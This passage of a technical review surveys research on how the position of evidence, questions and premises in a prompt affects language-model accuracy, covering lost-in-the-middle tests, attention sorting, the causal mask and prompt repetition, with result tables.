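The researchers also tested Gemini 1.5's accuracy by asking for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero. The model began to answer "one" when the string was about 300 digits long. It found a zero at the start of a string much more easily. This seems to support the claim that late details get lost, though the task is unusual. Alternating ones and zeros made it easier, and so did a hint that the answer was not necessarily a one. If a hint can recover the digit, the network had not lost it completely. The theorem describes a loss that no hint could repair, but it applies to long runs of the same token, not to a sentence about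 surfing in Tahiti.

### Position effects learned from training

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) argue in *Lost in the Middle* that models favor the beginning and end of a text because of the tasks they are trained on. Some tasks require information from anywhere in a long text, while others depend mostly on what came last. In their experiments, training on the first kind made models favor the beginning (primacy), training on the second made them favor the end (recency), and training on both produced the U-shape. They compare this to how people best recall the beginning and end of a list, and interpret the pattern as an adaptation to mixed demands rather than a true loss of information.

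Architecture still plays a part in their account. According to a summary in *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026), primacy appeared in GPT-2, Llama and recurrent networks, which all process text from left to right, but not in T5, whose encoder can draw on the text in both directions. Recurrent networks carry information forward one token at a time and need no attention layers, so the number of routes through attention cannot be the only source of primacy.

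Wu and colleagues found something similar when they trained small networks on sequences of eight labeled items, each followed by a query that matched one of the items. The networks had to give that item's label. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere, deeper networks favored early positions but showed no U-shape. A U-shape appeared only when the matches in training were always at either the first or the last position and the network had a positional encoding. With a causal mask alone, the network learned to favor the start but not the end. Training with matches that were always first, always in the middle or always last did not produce a U-shape either.

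These results are compatible with Chowdhury's because they measure different things. Salvatore and colleagues and Wu and colleagues tested how well networks retrieved information, while Chowdhury measured the influence of tokens in an untrained network that could not yet retrieve anything. Influence can therefore follow a U-shape before training even if the U-shape in accuracy is learned.

The strongest challenge to a purely architectural account is a mathematical analysis, *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, in which Huan and Yuan (2026) argue that masking and residual connections do not necessarily produce the effect. They use an adjoint method, which treats the layers of a network as a continuous process and works backward from the output to find how sensitive it is to each position. In their equations, a causal mask can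 amplify early positions, and a residual connection can preserve a preference for the end that already exists at the output. Neither is sufficient to produce a U-shape, but one follows if further conditions hold, for example if the contributions from different layers and different texts do not cancel out.

Herasimchyk and colleagues illustrate the same point with a prompt of three tokens. Position 3 puts 98 percent of its attention on token 2, and position 2 puts 99 percent on itself. This satisfies the assumption behind their proofs, yet with a moderate amount of mixing the middle token dominates, with the three tokens' influences at about 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14. Chowdhury's description of the effect as a structural inevitability is therefore too strong for trained networks, whose attention is far from uniform.

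Huan and Yuan also ran simulations, but these provide little evidence about real models. They used 48 positions with four numbers each and a fixed causal average in place of learned attention. The middle region had 0.14 times the influence it would have had under an even spread, compared with 3.23 for the left region and 1.35 for the right. The setup put 85 percent of the output's weight on the last token, which helps to explain the advantage on the right. Adjusting a separate gain for each position flattened the profile almost completely, but a real model shares its weights across positions and has no such controls.

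Further training seems able to improve accuracy when the evidence is in the middle of a prompt. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that additional training on long texts made Hunyuan-A13B better at predicting answers that depended on such evidence. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, McKinnon (2025) found no weakness in the middle when Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions. Neither result shows that all positions in the prompt came to influence the answer equally, because a model can answer correctly as long as the right token has enough influence.

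### Correcting attention for position

If uneven attention causes missed details, removing the effect of position from attention should help. Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Found in the Middle*. According to Chowdhury's summary, they found that models give more attention to the beginning and end of a prompt, whatever the content. When they estimated this effect and subtracted it, the models made significantly better use of information in the middle. Because the correction changed attention itself, the improvement is evidence that uneven attention was part of the problem in the models they tested.

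A more recent experiment found that such a correction is only partly effective. The experiment builds on Attention Sorting, which Peysakhovich and Lerer introduced in 2023. In this method, a program gives a model a question and a set of documents, measures how much attention each document receives as the model begins its answer, and moves the documents with the most attention to the end of the prompt. It then repeats the process, typically five times. If the model favors text near the end of the prompt, this gradually moves the relevant document to a good position.

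In *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) suspected that sorting had to be repeated only because position distorts the attention scores. They set aside the documents with the most attention, since one of them probably held the answer, and used the rest to estimate how much attention each position attracts by default. They then corrected the scores and sorted the documents once. The prompts were about 28,000 tokens long, with one relevant document among roughly 166.

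| Method | Accuracy, LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | Accuracy, YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.83% | 35.83% |
| One sort | 94.83% | 47.17% |
| One sort with corrected scores | 94.83% | 55.83% |
| Five sorts | 95.50% | 70.67% |

The correction made no difference for the LLaMA model, because a single ordinary sort already put the relevant document almost at the end. For the YaRN model, which gives much more weight to text near the end of the prompt, the correction closed 37 percent of the gap between one sort and five. Tang and colleagues chose the settings on the same questions they used for the final scores, which should have inflated their method's results. The finding that it fell short of five sorts is therefore more credible than the exact size of the gain. An automated research system designed and ran the experiment and wrote most of the paper, and both models date from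 the Llama 2 generation.

This experiment corrected the scores that decide the order of the documents. Unlike Hsieh and colleagues, it did not alter attention inside the network, so the model still read the new order with its usual position bias. The result shows that a better estimate of relevance from one pass could not replace repeated sorting in the YaRN model, but not how accurate that model would be if its attention no longer depended on position. Tang and colleagues suggest that each new order may also improve the attention scores for the next sort, but they did not measure this.

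## Experiments that move one detail through a prompt

To measure how position affects accuracy, researchers give a model a question and a set of documents, only one of which contains the answer. They repeat the test with that document in different positions and keep the rest of the prompt the same. For comparison, some also test the model without that document and with that document alone.

### Twenty documents and one answer

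The best-known version of this experiment comes from *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues. (The 2025 paper by Salvatore and colleagues has the same main title.) It uses 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. A search system supplied the distractors, which were the most relevant passages that did not contain the answer. With 20 documents, the percentage of right answers depended on the position of the right one:

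| Model | No documents | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Right document alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell 22 points when the document containing the answer moved from first to tenth among 20 documents. At tenth place, the model scored lower than it did with no documents at all. The U-shape was much shallower in other models. Claude-1.3's scores differed by only about 4 points across the five positions. LongChat-13B barely had a U-shape, because it did worst at the 15th position and recovered little at the end.

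Search engines list the best result first, so a model might have learned to rely more on early documents. The researchers shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly at the first position and rose slightly in the middle and at the end, but the U-shape remained. It also remained with random Wikipedia passages as distractors, although all the models scored higher.

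In a second task, the prompt listed up to 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, but the longer-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6 percent accuracy when the requested pair was in the worst position. Some models therefore had trouble even copying a string from the middle of a prompt.

The pattern also varied with the size and design of the model. Llama-2 with 7 billion weights was more accurate only when the detail was near the end of the prompt, while the versions with 13 billion and 70 billion were more accurate when it was near either end. MPT-30B's accuracy was U-shaped both before and after its training to follow instructions, though that training cut the gap between its best and worst positions from nearly 10 points to about 4. Flan-UL2, which processes the prompt with an encoder that has no causal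 mask, had a gap of only 1.9 points on prompts no longer than those in its training.

### Models without attention

*Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) used the same questions, with ten documents each, to compare Transformers with state-space models. A state-space model keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far and updates it with each token, instead of using attention.

They tested one Transformer, Pythia, and two state-space models from the Mamba family. All three have between 2.7 and 2.8 billion weights and learned from the same collection of text. Each model answered 800 questions with the right document in each of the ten positions. The table gives primacy (accuracy at the start minus accuracy in the middle) and recency (accuracy at the end minus accuracy in the middle), with 95 percent confidence intervals:

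| Model | Primacy | Recency | Accuracy without the right document | Accuracy with it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (Transformer) | +0.052 (0.032 to 0.072) | +0.075 (0.054 to 0.097) | 0.091 | 0.640 |
| Mamba | −0.001 (−0.016 to 0.014) | +0.077 (0.058 to 0.097) | 0.115 | 0.615 |
| Mamba-2 | −0.018 (−0.034 to −0.003) | +0.105 (0.086 to 0.124) | 0.128 | 0.619 |

The Transformer gave about 42 more right answers when the evidence was at the start than when it was in the middle, and 60 more when it was at the end. All three models did best when the evidence came last, but only the Transformer also did better with it at the start than in the middle.

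The models also differ in depth and positional encoding, so these results don't establish that attention causes primacy. Behera and colleagues made a closer comparison between two larger Mamba-2 models, one of which has a few attention layers. Primacy was 0.027 with those layers and 0.008 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Salvatore and colleagues also found primacy in recurrent networks, so attention is not necessary for it.

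Changing the prompt had effects as large as the difference between the two designs. On 200 of the questions, another template cut a Transformer's primacy from 0.070 to 0.005. Stating the question both before and after the documents gave a state-space model a primacy of 0.103, when it had shown none before. Stating it only before the documents cut recency from 0.070 to 0.010. These variants changed several features of the prompt at once, so the cause is unclear. They do show that a position curve depends on the prompt format as well as the model, and may not hold for another template.

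Behera and colleagues call all these results exploratory. They set aside another 1,855 questions to confirm them and have not yet used them.

### Larger models and longer prompts

The U-shape has become much shallower in larger models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 20-document test with 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the gap between the best and worst of five positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, but 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's gap is about ten questions out of 500, so it could easily be chance. Most of the models still did better at the ends than in the middle. The gaps were often larger in the other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

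When DeepSeek's models reasoned at length before answering, their performance varied less with the detail's position in the prompt. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which this reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3.2. Without it, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents on 38 percent of the questions and to pick out the most relevant document on another 28 percent. Extended reasoning may therefore help models choose among documents as well as find the right one.

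McKinnon tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on much longer prompts, using the transcript of the sitcom *Friends* with 20 invented snippets of dialogue inserted at even intervals. In one, Monica tells Phoebe that her favorite ice cream is honey lavender. Without extended reasoning, the model correctly answered all 26 questions about the snippets at each of seven prompt lengths, the longest of which filled 92 percent of its million-token context window.

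Even with a perfect score on 26 questions, the true error rate could be as high as about 11 percent. The larger limitation is that no other snippet named a competing favorite flavor for Monica. McKinnon lists competing and contradictory facts as a subject for future work.

Other tests on long prompts have also found clear position effects, often favoring the end. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with the most recent text. On long inputs, they often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start, the opposite of a primacy effect. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, three open models with 12 to 14 billion weights also did best when the evidence was in the last tenth of a 32,000-token prompt. Evidence placed early or in the middle gave them little of the benefit it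 gave when shown alone.

The effect of position also depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), models did worst in the middle when they had to supply words or paragraphs, but most did best there when they had to choose a missing sentence. The paper attributes this exception to shallow clues, such as overlapping words and simple connectors, rather than to better understanding of the middle.

### A math problem among other math problems

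Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, varied how much the surrounding text resembles the task. Their test, Context Rot Evaluation, places a whole math word problem, rather than one piece of evidence, in the middle or at the very end of the prompt. The rest of the prompt is one of three kinds of filler: other math problems with worked solutions, similar problems without answers, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news.

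They tested nine models with prompts of 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, using 50 problems for each combination. The table shows the percentage of right answers at the longest length, first with the problem at the end and then with it in the middle. (For DeepSeek-V3.2, the filler was slightly shorter, at 60,000 tokens.)

| Model | Worked solutions | Unanswered problems | Unrelated prose |
|---|---|---|---|
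| Qwen 2.5-7B | 94 → 0 | 92 → 4 | 90 → 58 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 → 8 | 98 → 4 | 98 → 100 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90 → 56 | 82 → 34 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 → 98 | 98 → 76 | 98 → 96 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98 → 92 | 96 → 60 | 98 → 96 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 → 68 | 84 → 30 | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 → 98 | 100 → 50 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 → 96 | 100 → 82 | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 → 96 | 98 → 64 | – |

MiMo-v2-Flash fell by 88 points when the problem was surrounded by worked solutions, but did not fall when it was surrounded by unrelated prose. Distance from the end alone therefore cannot explain its failure; the type of filler also matters. The four models in the bottom rows are newer releases from the same companies. Three of them barely changed with worked solutions, but all four lost between 18 and 54 points with unanswered problems. Three of the four used extended reasoning, which did not protect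 them as it had in the 20-document test. Only Qwen had a large and statistically clear drop with unrelated prose.

The effect of length was less regular. With worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash's loss grew from 12 points at 8,000 tokens to 24 at 32,000 and 88 at 64,000. With unanswered problems, it lost 76, 20 and 94 points at those lengths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost the most at the shortest length.

Each score is based on only 50 problems, so small differences are weak evidence. Only six of the 27 comparisons with worked solutions passed a strict significance test. In a repeat run with unanswered problems, DeepSeek-V3.2's score for the middle position rose from 76 to 90 percent, but Qwen and MiMo-v2-Flash again showed large drops.

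A more basic flaw in the unanswered filler is that it looks much like the problem the model has to solve, so it may be unclear which problem to answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not fully separate this interference from sensitivity to position. In the 20-document tests, by contrast, the question stays in one place and only the evidence moves. Context Rot Evaluation is therefore better evidence that models can fail to identify the task than that they miss a detail.

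### Copying the problem to the end

Zhang and colleagues then added a second copy of the problem to the prompt, testing at 8,000 tokens with the filler that had lowered each model's score the most. With both copies in the middle, MiMo-v2-Flash's score rose from 22 to 70 percent and Kimi k2.5's from 40 to 92, but Qwen's stayed at 4. With one copy in the middle and the other at the end, all nine models scored within 4 points of their results with a single copy at the end.

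The researchers repeated the test at 64,000 tokens, with worked solutions, on the four older models that had lost accuracy. MiMo-v2-Flash and Kimi k2.5 again scored about as well as they did with the problem only at the end. Qwen scored 84 percent instead of 94, and GLM-4.7-FlashX scored 78 percent instead of 90.

This shows that the models could still solve the problem among so much filler, but a copy at the end also recreates the condition in which they had already done well. Zhang and colleagues treat the test as a consistency check, not a remedy. The second copy makes the problem more recent, more frequent and more conspicuous at once. Repeating the problem in the middle helps separate these effects because it adds a copy without putting one at the end. That was enough for Kimi k2.5 but did not help Qwen.

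### Wrong answers taken from the surrounding text

Many of the models' wrong answers matched the answer to one of the filler problems. For the five older models, this was true of 76 percent of errors when the target problem was in the middle of the prompt and 22 percent when it was at the end.

Some of these matches are coincidences, because the answers are often small whole numbers and a longer prompt contains more of them. With the problem at the end, the share of Qwen's errors that matched a filler answer rose from 11 percent at 8,000 tokens to 36 percent at 32,000. The most convincing evidence comes from the 8,000-token prompts with worked solutions, where all of Qwen's errors in the middle condition matched the answer to the last filler problem. Qwen apparently gave the solution that came just before its response.

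The explanation fits some models better than others. At 64,000 tokens with worked solutions, 98 percent of the middle-position errors by Qwen and MiMo-v2-Flash matched a filler answer, compared with 55 percent of those by GLM-4.7-FlashX. DeepSeek-V3.2 made few errors at 8,000 tokens, and fewer than a fifth of them matched a filler answer.

In a smaller test with multiple-choice science questions, all nine models did worse when the task was in the middle of the prompt, by 6 to 40 points, but only Qwen's drop was statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues also tested three models with unanswered questions as filler. With the task at the end of the prompt, these models scored 28 to 46 points lower than they did without filler, so similar text can mislead a model even when the task is in the best position.

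### When the last passage does worst

In *Lost at the End*, a 2026 study by Liu, Gu and colleagues, models did clearly worse when the evidence came at the end. The researchers gave the models a picture, a question about it and ten Wikipedia passages, one of which contained the answer. The other nine were the wrong passages that a strong search system had ranked highest. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights answered about 500 questions from each of two benchmarks.

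On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 45.2 percent with the right passage first, 32.3 percent with it in the middle and 28.6 percent with it last. In all six combinations of model and benchmark, scores were 16 to 26 points higher with the passage first than with it last. Scores for the middle and last positions were usually close. The one clear exception was Qwen3-VL-8B on the second benchmark, which scored 3 points higher with the passage last than with it in the middle.

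The pictures did not cause the gap between the first and last positions. When Liu and colleagues removed them and kept the rest of the prompt, the gap stayed at least as large in all three combinations they tested. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the first benchmark, it grew from 16.5 to 22.6 points. An earlier version of the paper had concluded that pictures amplify the bias, but the researchers withdrew that claim after running this test.

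As in Context Rot Evaluation, wrong answers often came from other text in the prompt. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked who operates Dresden's main railway station, with the right passage last, it named an operator of the Munich underground from a passage about Munich. Distractors accounted for 30 percent of its errors when the right passage came first and 57 percent when it came last.

The highest-ranked distractor usually came first, so the model might have chosen it for its relevance rather than its position. To test this, Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the distractors. The model then took its answer from the least relevant distractor, now first, 73 times, and from the most relevant one, now just before the right passage, seven times.

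They also tested the value of a second passage with the answer, using 240 questions:

| Position of the passages with the answer | Right answers |
|---|---|
| First only | 50.8% |
| Last only | 34.6% |
| First and last | 53.8% |
| Middle and last | 41.7% |

One useful passage at the start helped more than two elsewhere. This suggests that the model relies especially on the first passage, rather than losing accuracy steadily toward the end. In a larger version of the model, with 32 billion weights, the gap between first and last shrank to 10.5 points.

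The same three models showed smaller gaps, of 5 to 7 points, on text-only questions from the 2023 test. The models still favored the start, whereas Llama-2 with 7 billion weights had favored only the end. Model size alone therefore does not determine which end a model favors.

### Training that flattens the curve

Further training can largely remove the effect. In *LONGCRAFTER*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 2,000 training examples based on long documents. The sample answers quote a supporting passage at each step of their reasoning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on these examples, and trained other copies of the same models on 2,000 examples from each of four existing datasets.

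They then placed the right document at five positions among 20 documents and measured how accurately the models found it. The models trained on LongCrafter's examples were nearly perfect at every position. The others did worse as the document moved later. Accuracy fell to about 71 percent for Llama trained on a dataset called LongFaith, and to about 40 percent for Qwen trained on one called LongReward.

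The copies had the same architecture and saw the same number of examples, so the training data must account for most of the difference. This is strong evidence that architecture doesn't fix the position curve. The comparison doesn't show which feature of the data matters, because the datasets differ in tasks and documents as well as in their use of quotations. The evidence is also limited because Yuan and colleagues were testing their own method, and because finding a document is easier than using it in a complex answer.

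### New attention mechanisms

Another approach is to change the architecture. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) ask in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* whether recent designs make models use long prompts more evenly. One of these designs, Kimi K3, has a million-token context window and replaces most ordinary attention layers with layers that carry a fixed-size state.

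Rizwan and colleagues trained four models with about a million weights each and tested them on prompts of 96 to 768 tokens, not the million tokens implied by the title. They have published a plan for testing Kimi K3 itself, but no results. The two small models based on Kimi K3's design never learned the task, so their scores can't show the effect of position.

When prompts were 96 tokens long, as in training, the model with ordinary attention did better with evidence near the start. At 768 tokens it did better with evidence near the end, finding 35.8 percent of the answers in the last quarter of the prompt and 20.6 percent in the first. A similar model with a gate that can reduce the output of attention scored about 36 percent in the first and last quarters and lower in between.

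Even these results are weak. A model could score 25 percent by guessing among the four values in the prompt, and the ordinary model averaged only 26.3 percent at 768 tokens. At 96 tokens, the advantage of placing the detail at the start varied so much between training runs that it could be due to chance. The experiments don't show whether new attention mechanisms help models use all parts of a million-token prompt more evenly.

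### Are late details the ones that models miss?

The best and worst positions differ widely between experiments:

| Setting | Best position | Worst position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 20 documents | First | Middle | *Lost in the Middle* |
| Llama-2 7B, 20 documents | End | Away from the end | *Lost in the Middle* |
| Prompts of up to 128,000 tokens | End | Start or middle | *HELMET* |
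| Three open models, 32,000 tokens | Last tenth | Start and middle | *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* |
| Small Transformer, ten documents | End | Middle | Behera and colleagues |
| Small state-space models, ten documents | End | Start and middle, nearly level | Behera and colleagues |
| Models up to GPT-5.2, 20 documents | Usually start or end | Usually middle, often by a few points | Li and colleagues |
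| Choosing a missing sentence | Middle | Nearer the ends | *MGAL* |
| Math problem among similar problems | End | Middle (no test at the start) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, unrelated facts | No difference | No difference | McKinnon |
| Questions about pictures, ten passages | First | Usually middle or last | Liu and colleagues |
| Training on LongFaith or LongReward | Early | Late | Yuan and colleagues |
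| Training on LongCrafter | No difference | No difference | Yuan and colleagues |
| Tiny attention model, 768 tokens | End | Start | Rizwan and colleagues |

The claim that models miss late details is right about some models but wrong as a general rule. The end is the best position in seven of these 14 rows, and it is clearly among the worst only for questions about pictures and for models trained on certain datasets.

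The claim that models miss details late in a prompt has more support if "late" includes positions before the very end. When the detail was in the 15th of 20 documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo did only 1.6 points better than at its worst position, and LongChat-13B did worse than at any other position. The advantage of being near the end can be limited to the last few passages, so a detail three-quarters of the way through a long prompt may be at least as likely to be missed as one in the middle.

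## Placing the question before or after the evidence

The experiments described so far mostly moved one piece of evidence and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The order of larger parts, such as a document and the question about it, can matter even more. The causal mask is a more direct explanation for this effect.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, compared two versions of the same multiple-choice reading tests, one with the passage before the question and its four options, and one with the passage last. They tested 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 9 billion weights, and counted the option letter with the highest probability as each model's answer.

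| Test | Passage first | Passage last |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic questions from civil service exams) | 39.1% | 32.9% |
| SciQ (science) | 94.2% | 86.9% |
| RACE-M (middle school reading) | 74.3% | 49.6% |
| RACE-H (high school reading) | 69.5% | 48.8% |
| Average | 69.3% | 54.5% |

With the passage last, the models did about as well as they did with no passage. Putting it last lowered scores more on the two RACE tests, which have longer passages. Length may not be the reason, because scores on LogiQA and SciQ had less room to drop. LogiQA scores were not far above the 25 percent that guessing would give, and the models could answer most SciQ questions even with the passage last.

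### Three explanations for the gap

Ok and Lee conclude that familiarity with passage-first tests from training data is not the main reason models do better in that format. If models had picked up this habit from training on instructions, base models should have a smaller gap, but the gap was about 14 to 15 points in both base and instruction-trained models. Adding five solved examples in the passage-last format raised accuracy by only 3 points. Their conclusion is probably right, but base models could also have learned the usual layout from ordinary text.

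The models can still recall the options after processing the passage, so forgetting is not the cause. When asked to repeat the options, they reproduced 94.7 percent of them with the passage last and 93.5 percent with it first.

The remaining explanation is the causal mask. When the options come before the passage, the network computes their representations from the question and the options alone, so those representations are the same whatever the passage contains.

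Models without this restriction support the explanation. Flan-T5 lost only 2.3 points on average when the passage came last, and Dream, a diffusion model that can draw on later tokens within a block of text, had almost no gap. BERT and similar models had no gap, but they scored at chance, so their results are not evidence either way. FalconMamba-7B, a state-space model, lost 18.5 points, which suggests that the problem affects any network that processes text strictly from left to right, with or without attention.

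### Cutting and restoring the connection

Ok and Lee then changed what the options could draw on:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Passage first, with attention from the options to the passage blocked | 69.3% | 42.5% |
| Passage last, with option representations copied from a passage-first run | 54.5% | 60.5% |
| Passage last, with the options repeated after it | 54.5% | 62.8% |

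The averages hide large differences between model families. Blocking attention lowered the Llama models' scores by about 13 points and the Gemma models' by about 11, close to the drop from moving the passage to the end. The Qwen models lost about 40 points, and several fell to chance. Moving the passage lowered their scores by only about 16 points, so the block must have disrupted something else as well. Copying the representations helped most of the Qwen and Gemma models but lowered the Llama average by about a point.

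Repeating the options is a more natural test because it doesn't alter the network. The gain more likely comes from better access to the passage than from having the options closer to the answer, because the models could already recall the options almost perfectly.

### Why the final token does not repair the loss

The last token of the prompt can draw on the passage, the question and the options in either order, so the information is available, but the network has more processing left to do.

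Suppose the options for the Olympic question include "Paris only" and "Paris and Tahiti". If the passage comes first, the network can compare each option with the passage while processing that option, so the last token only has to combine the results. If the passage comes last, the network processes the options before the evidence and has to match all four with it when producing the answer. Ok and Lee call this a single-step bottleneck.

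The name slightly overstates the restriction. When the passage follows the options, the network can use them while processing the passage, so it could do part of the matching then. Ok and Lee acknowledge that the mask does not rule out a correct answer, but their results show that current models do not make up for the missing comparisons.

Written reasoning gives a model more chances to connect the question with the passage, because every token it generates comes after the whole prompt. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.4 percent with the passage first and 75.5 percent with it last. When it reasoned step by step, the gap fell from 11.8 points to 2.0. Reasoning also halved the gap in the 21 smaller models, but their accuracy with reasoning was only 58.1 percent when the passage came first and 50.6 percent when it came last. Those answers were scored differently from the ones without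 reasoning, so the figures do not show that reasoning made the small models worse, but they are only weak evidence that it helped.

The effect also appears outside multiple choice. Ten models answered questions in their own words using one relevant passage and four distractors. Their answers scored 15 points higher on a measure of word overlap when the question followed the passages. Putting the question first also moved it farther from the answer, so the mask may not explain the whole difference.

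### Repeating the whole prompt

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tried to get around the mask by sending the prompt twice. In a 100-token prompt, the tenth token can draw on only ten tokens, counting itself, but its second copy can draw on 110, including the entire first copy.

The three Google researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, in February and March 2025. When the models did not reason before answering, repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never significantly reduced it. The researchers used a loose threshold for significance, but chance alone would have produced only about seven significant results, split between gains and losses. Adding full stops to make the prompt equally long did not help, so the benefit came from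 the repeated text.

Repeating the prompt improved accuracy more when the options came before the question. The most striking gain was on an artificial task, finding the 25th name in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21 to 97 percent. The instruction came after the list, so the model read the names the first time without knowing which one to find.

When the models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt helped in five of 28 combinations, hurt in one and made no significant difference in 22. That is little more than chance would produce. Leviathan and colleagues point out that reasoning often starts by restating the request, so the model already writes a second copy of it.

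A third copy often helped further on the list tasks. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) also found that each extra copy improved models fine-tuned to label individual tokens. Earlier work had found no benefit beyond the second copy on tasks about a text as a whole. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question neither helped nor hurt on three question-answering datasets.

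### What a second copy costs

Leviathan and colleagues found that repeating the prompt did not lengthen the answers. It usually did not slow them down either, because a model can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but Claude models did take longer with very long requests.

A second copy of the prompt still doubles the memory needed for keys and values and quadruples the work of attention, which grows with the square of the prompt's length, according to *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's tests on short prompts of roughly 235 tokens, total computation for the prompt only doubled. The fourfold increase in attention matters more for long documents, and two copies may not fit in the context window.

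The benefit is also less consistent than the Google results suggest. For Qwen2.5-3B, full repetition raised the average over seven benchmarks from 66.9 to 68.5 percent, but the score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 62.5 to 60.3. Widjaja and colleagues got nearly the same average, 68.3 percent, by repeating only about 15 percent of the tokens. They trained a small add-on network to pick the tokens with the highest log-loss, on the theory that these are the hardest to recover from the surrounding text. Their method used about 60 percent of the memory and 79 percent of the computation of full repetition.

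### Premises in the order of the proof

The order of facts within a prompt can also affect a model's answer, even when it makes no logical difference. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave four models puzzles made of facts and "if…then" rules. A model got credit only for a completely valid proof. The table shows results for proofs that needed 12 rules, with no irrelevant rules in the prompt.

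| Model | Valid proofs, rules in proof order | Valid proofs, rules in random order | Invented facts, proof order | Invented facts, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 82.0% | 1.5% | 10.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 65.5% | 8.5% | 21.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 0.5% | 35.5% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 50.5% | 57.0% |

The models tended to apply the rules in the order they appeared in the prompt. When the next rule needed a fact they had not yet proved, they sometimes made that fact up. The order of the prompt therefore led to invented facts, even though nothing was missing from it. GPT-3.5-turbo, by contrast, more often claimed that no proof existed.

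Chen and colleagues also reordered 220 school math problems. In one, a man withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, and only the last sentence before the question mentions that he lost ten bills on the way home. One model subtracted the ten bills at the end and answered 290 five-dollar bills instead of 240. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1 to 85.0 percent on the reordered problems. This drop is probably larger than usual, because the researchers searched for orders that made a model fail.

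Later studies found that the best order depends on the model. When *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) shuffled the arguments in its puzzles, GPT-4o's score rose by 8 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 16. GPT-4o worked from top to bottom in both versions, and in one example the shuffled order happened to suit that approach. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), putting the specific premise before the general one raised Code Llama 13B from 0 to about 80 percent on one type of inference, while GPT-4 Turbo did worse. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that most of the models it tested committed fewer fallacies when the premises were reversed.

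### Premise order in reasoning models

Reasoning should help with premises as it does with passages, since a model that writes out its steps can put them in a useful order. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) tested models that did not write out their steps. Those trained on premises in a fixed order almost always solved five-step problems, but those trained on shuffled premises solved only about 40 percent.

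Results for recent models are mostly encouraging. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) described lines of 4 to 1,024 people with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked models about the two people at the ends. Reshuffling the statements changed the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by at most 1.4 points, even with little or no reasoning. Rewording the statements as "Bob is behind Amy" lowered accuracy by a further 9 to 11 points.

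Both versions were in random order, so the small effect of reshuffling does not contradict the 2024 results. The task also has a shortcut, because the people at the ends each appear in only one statement, and either statement is enough to answer the question.

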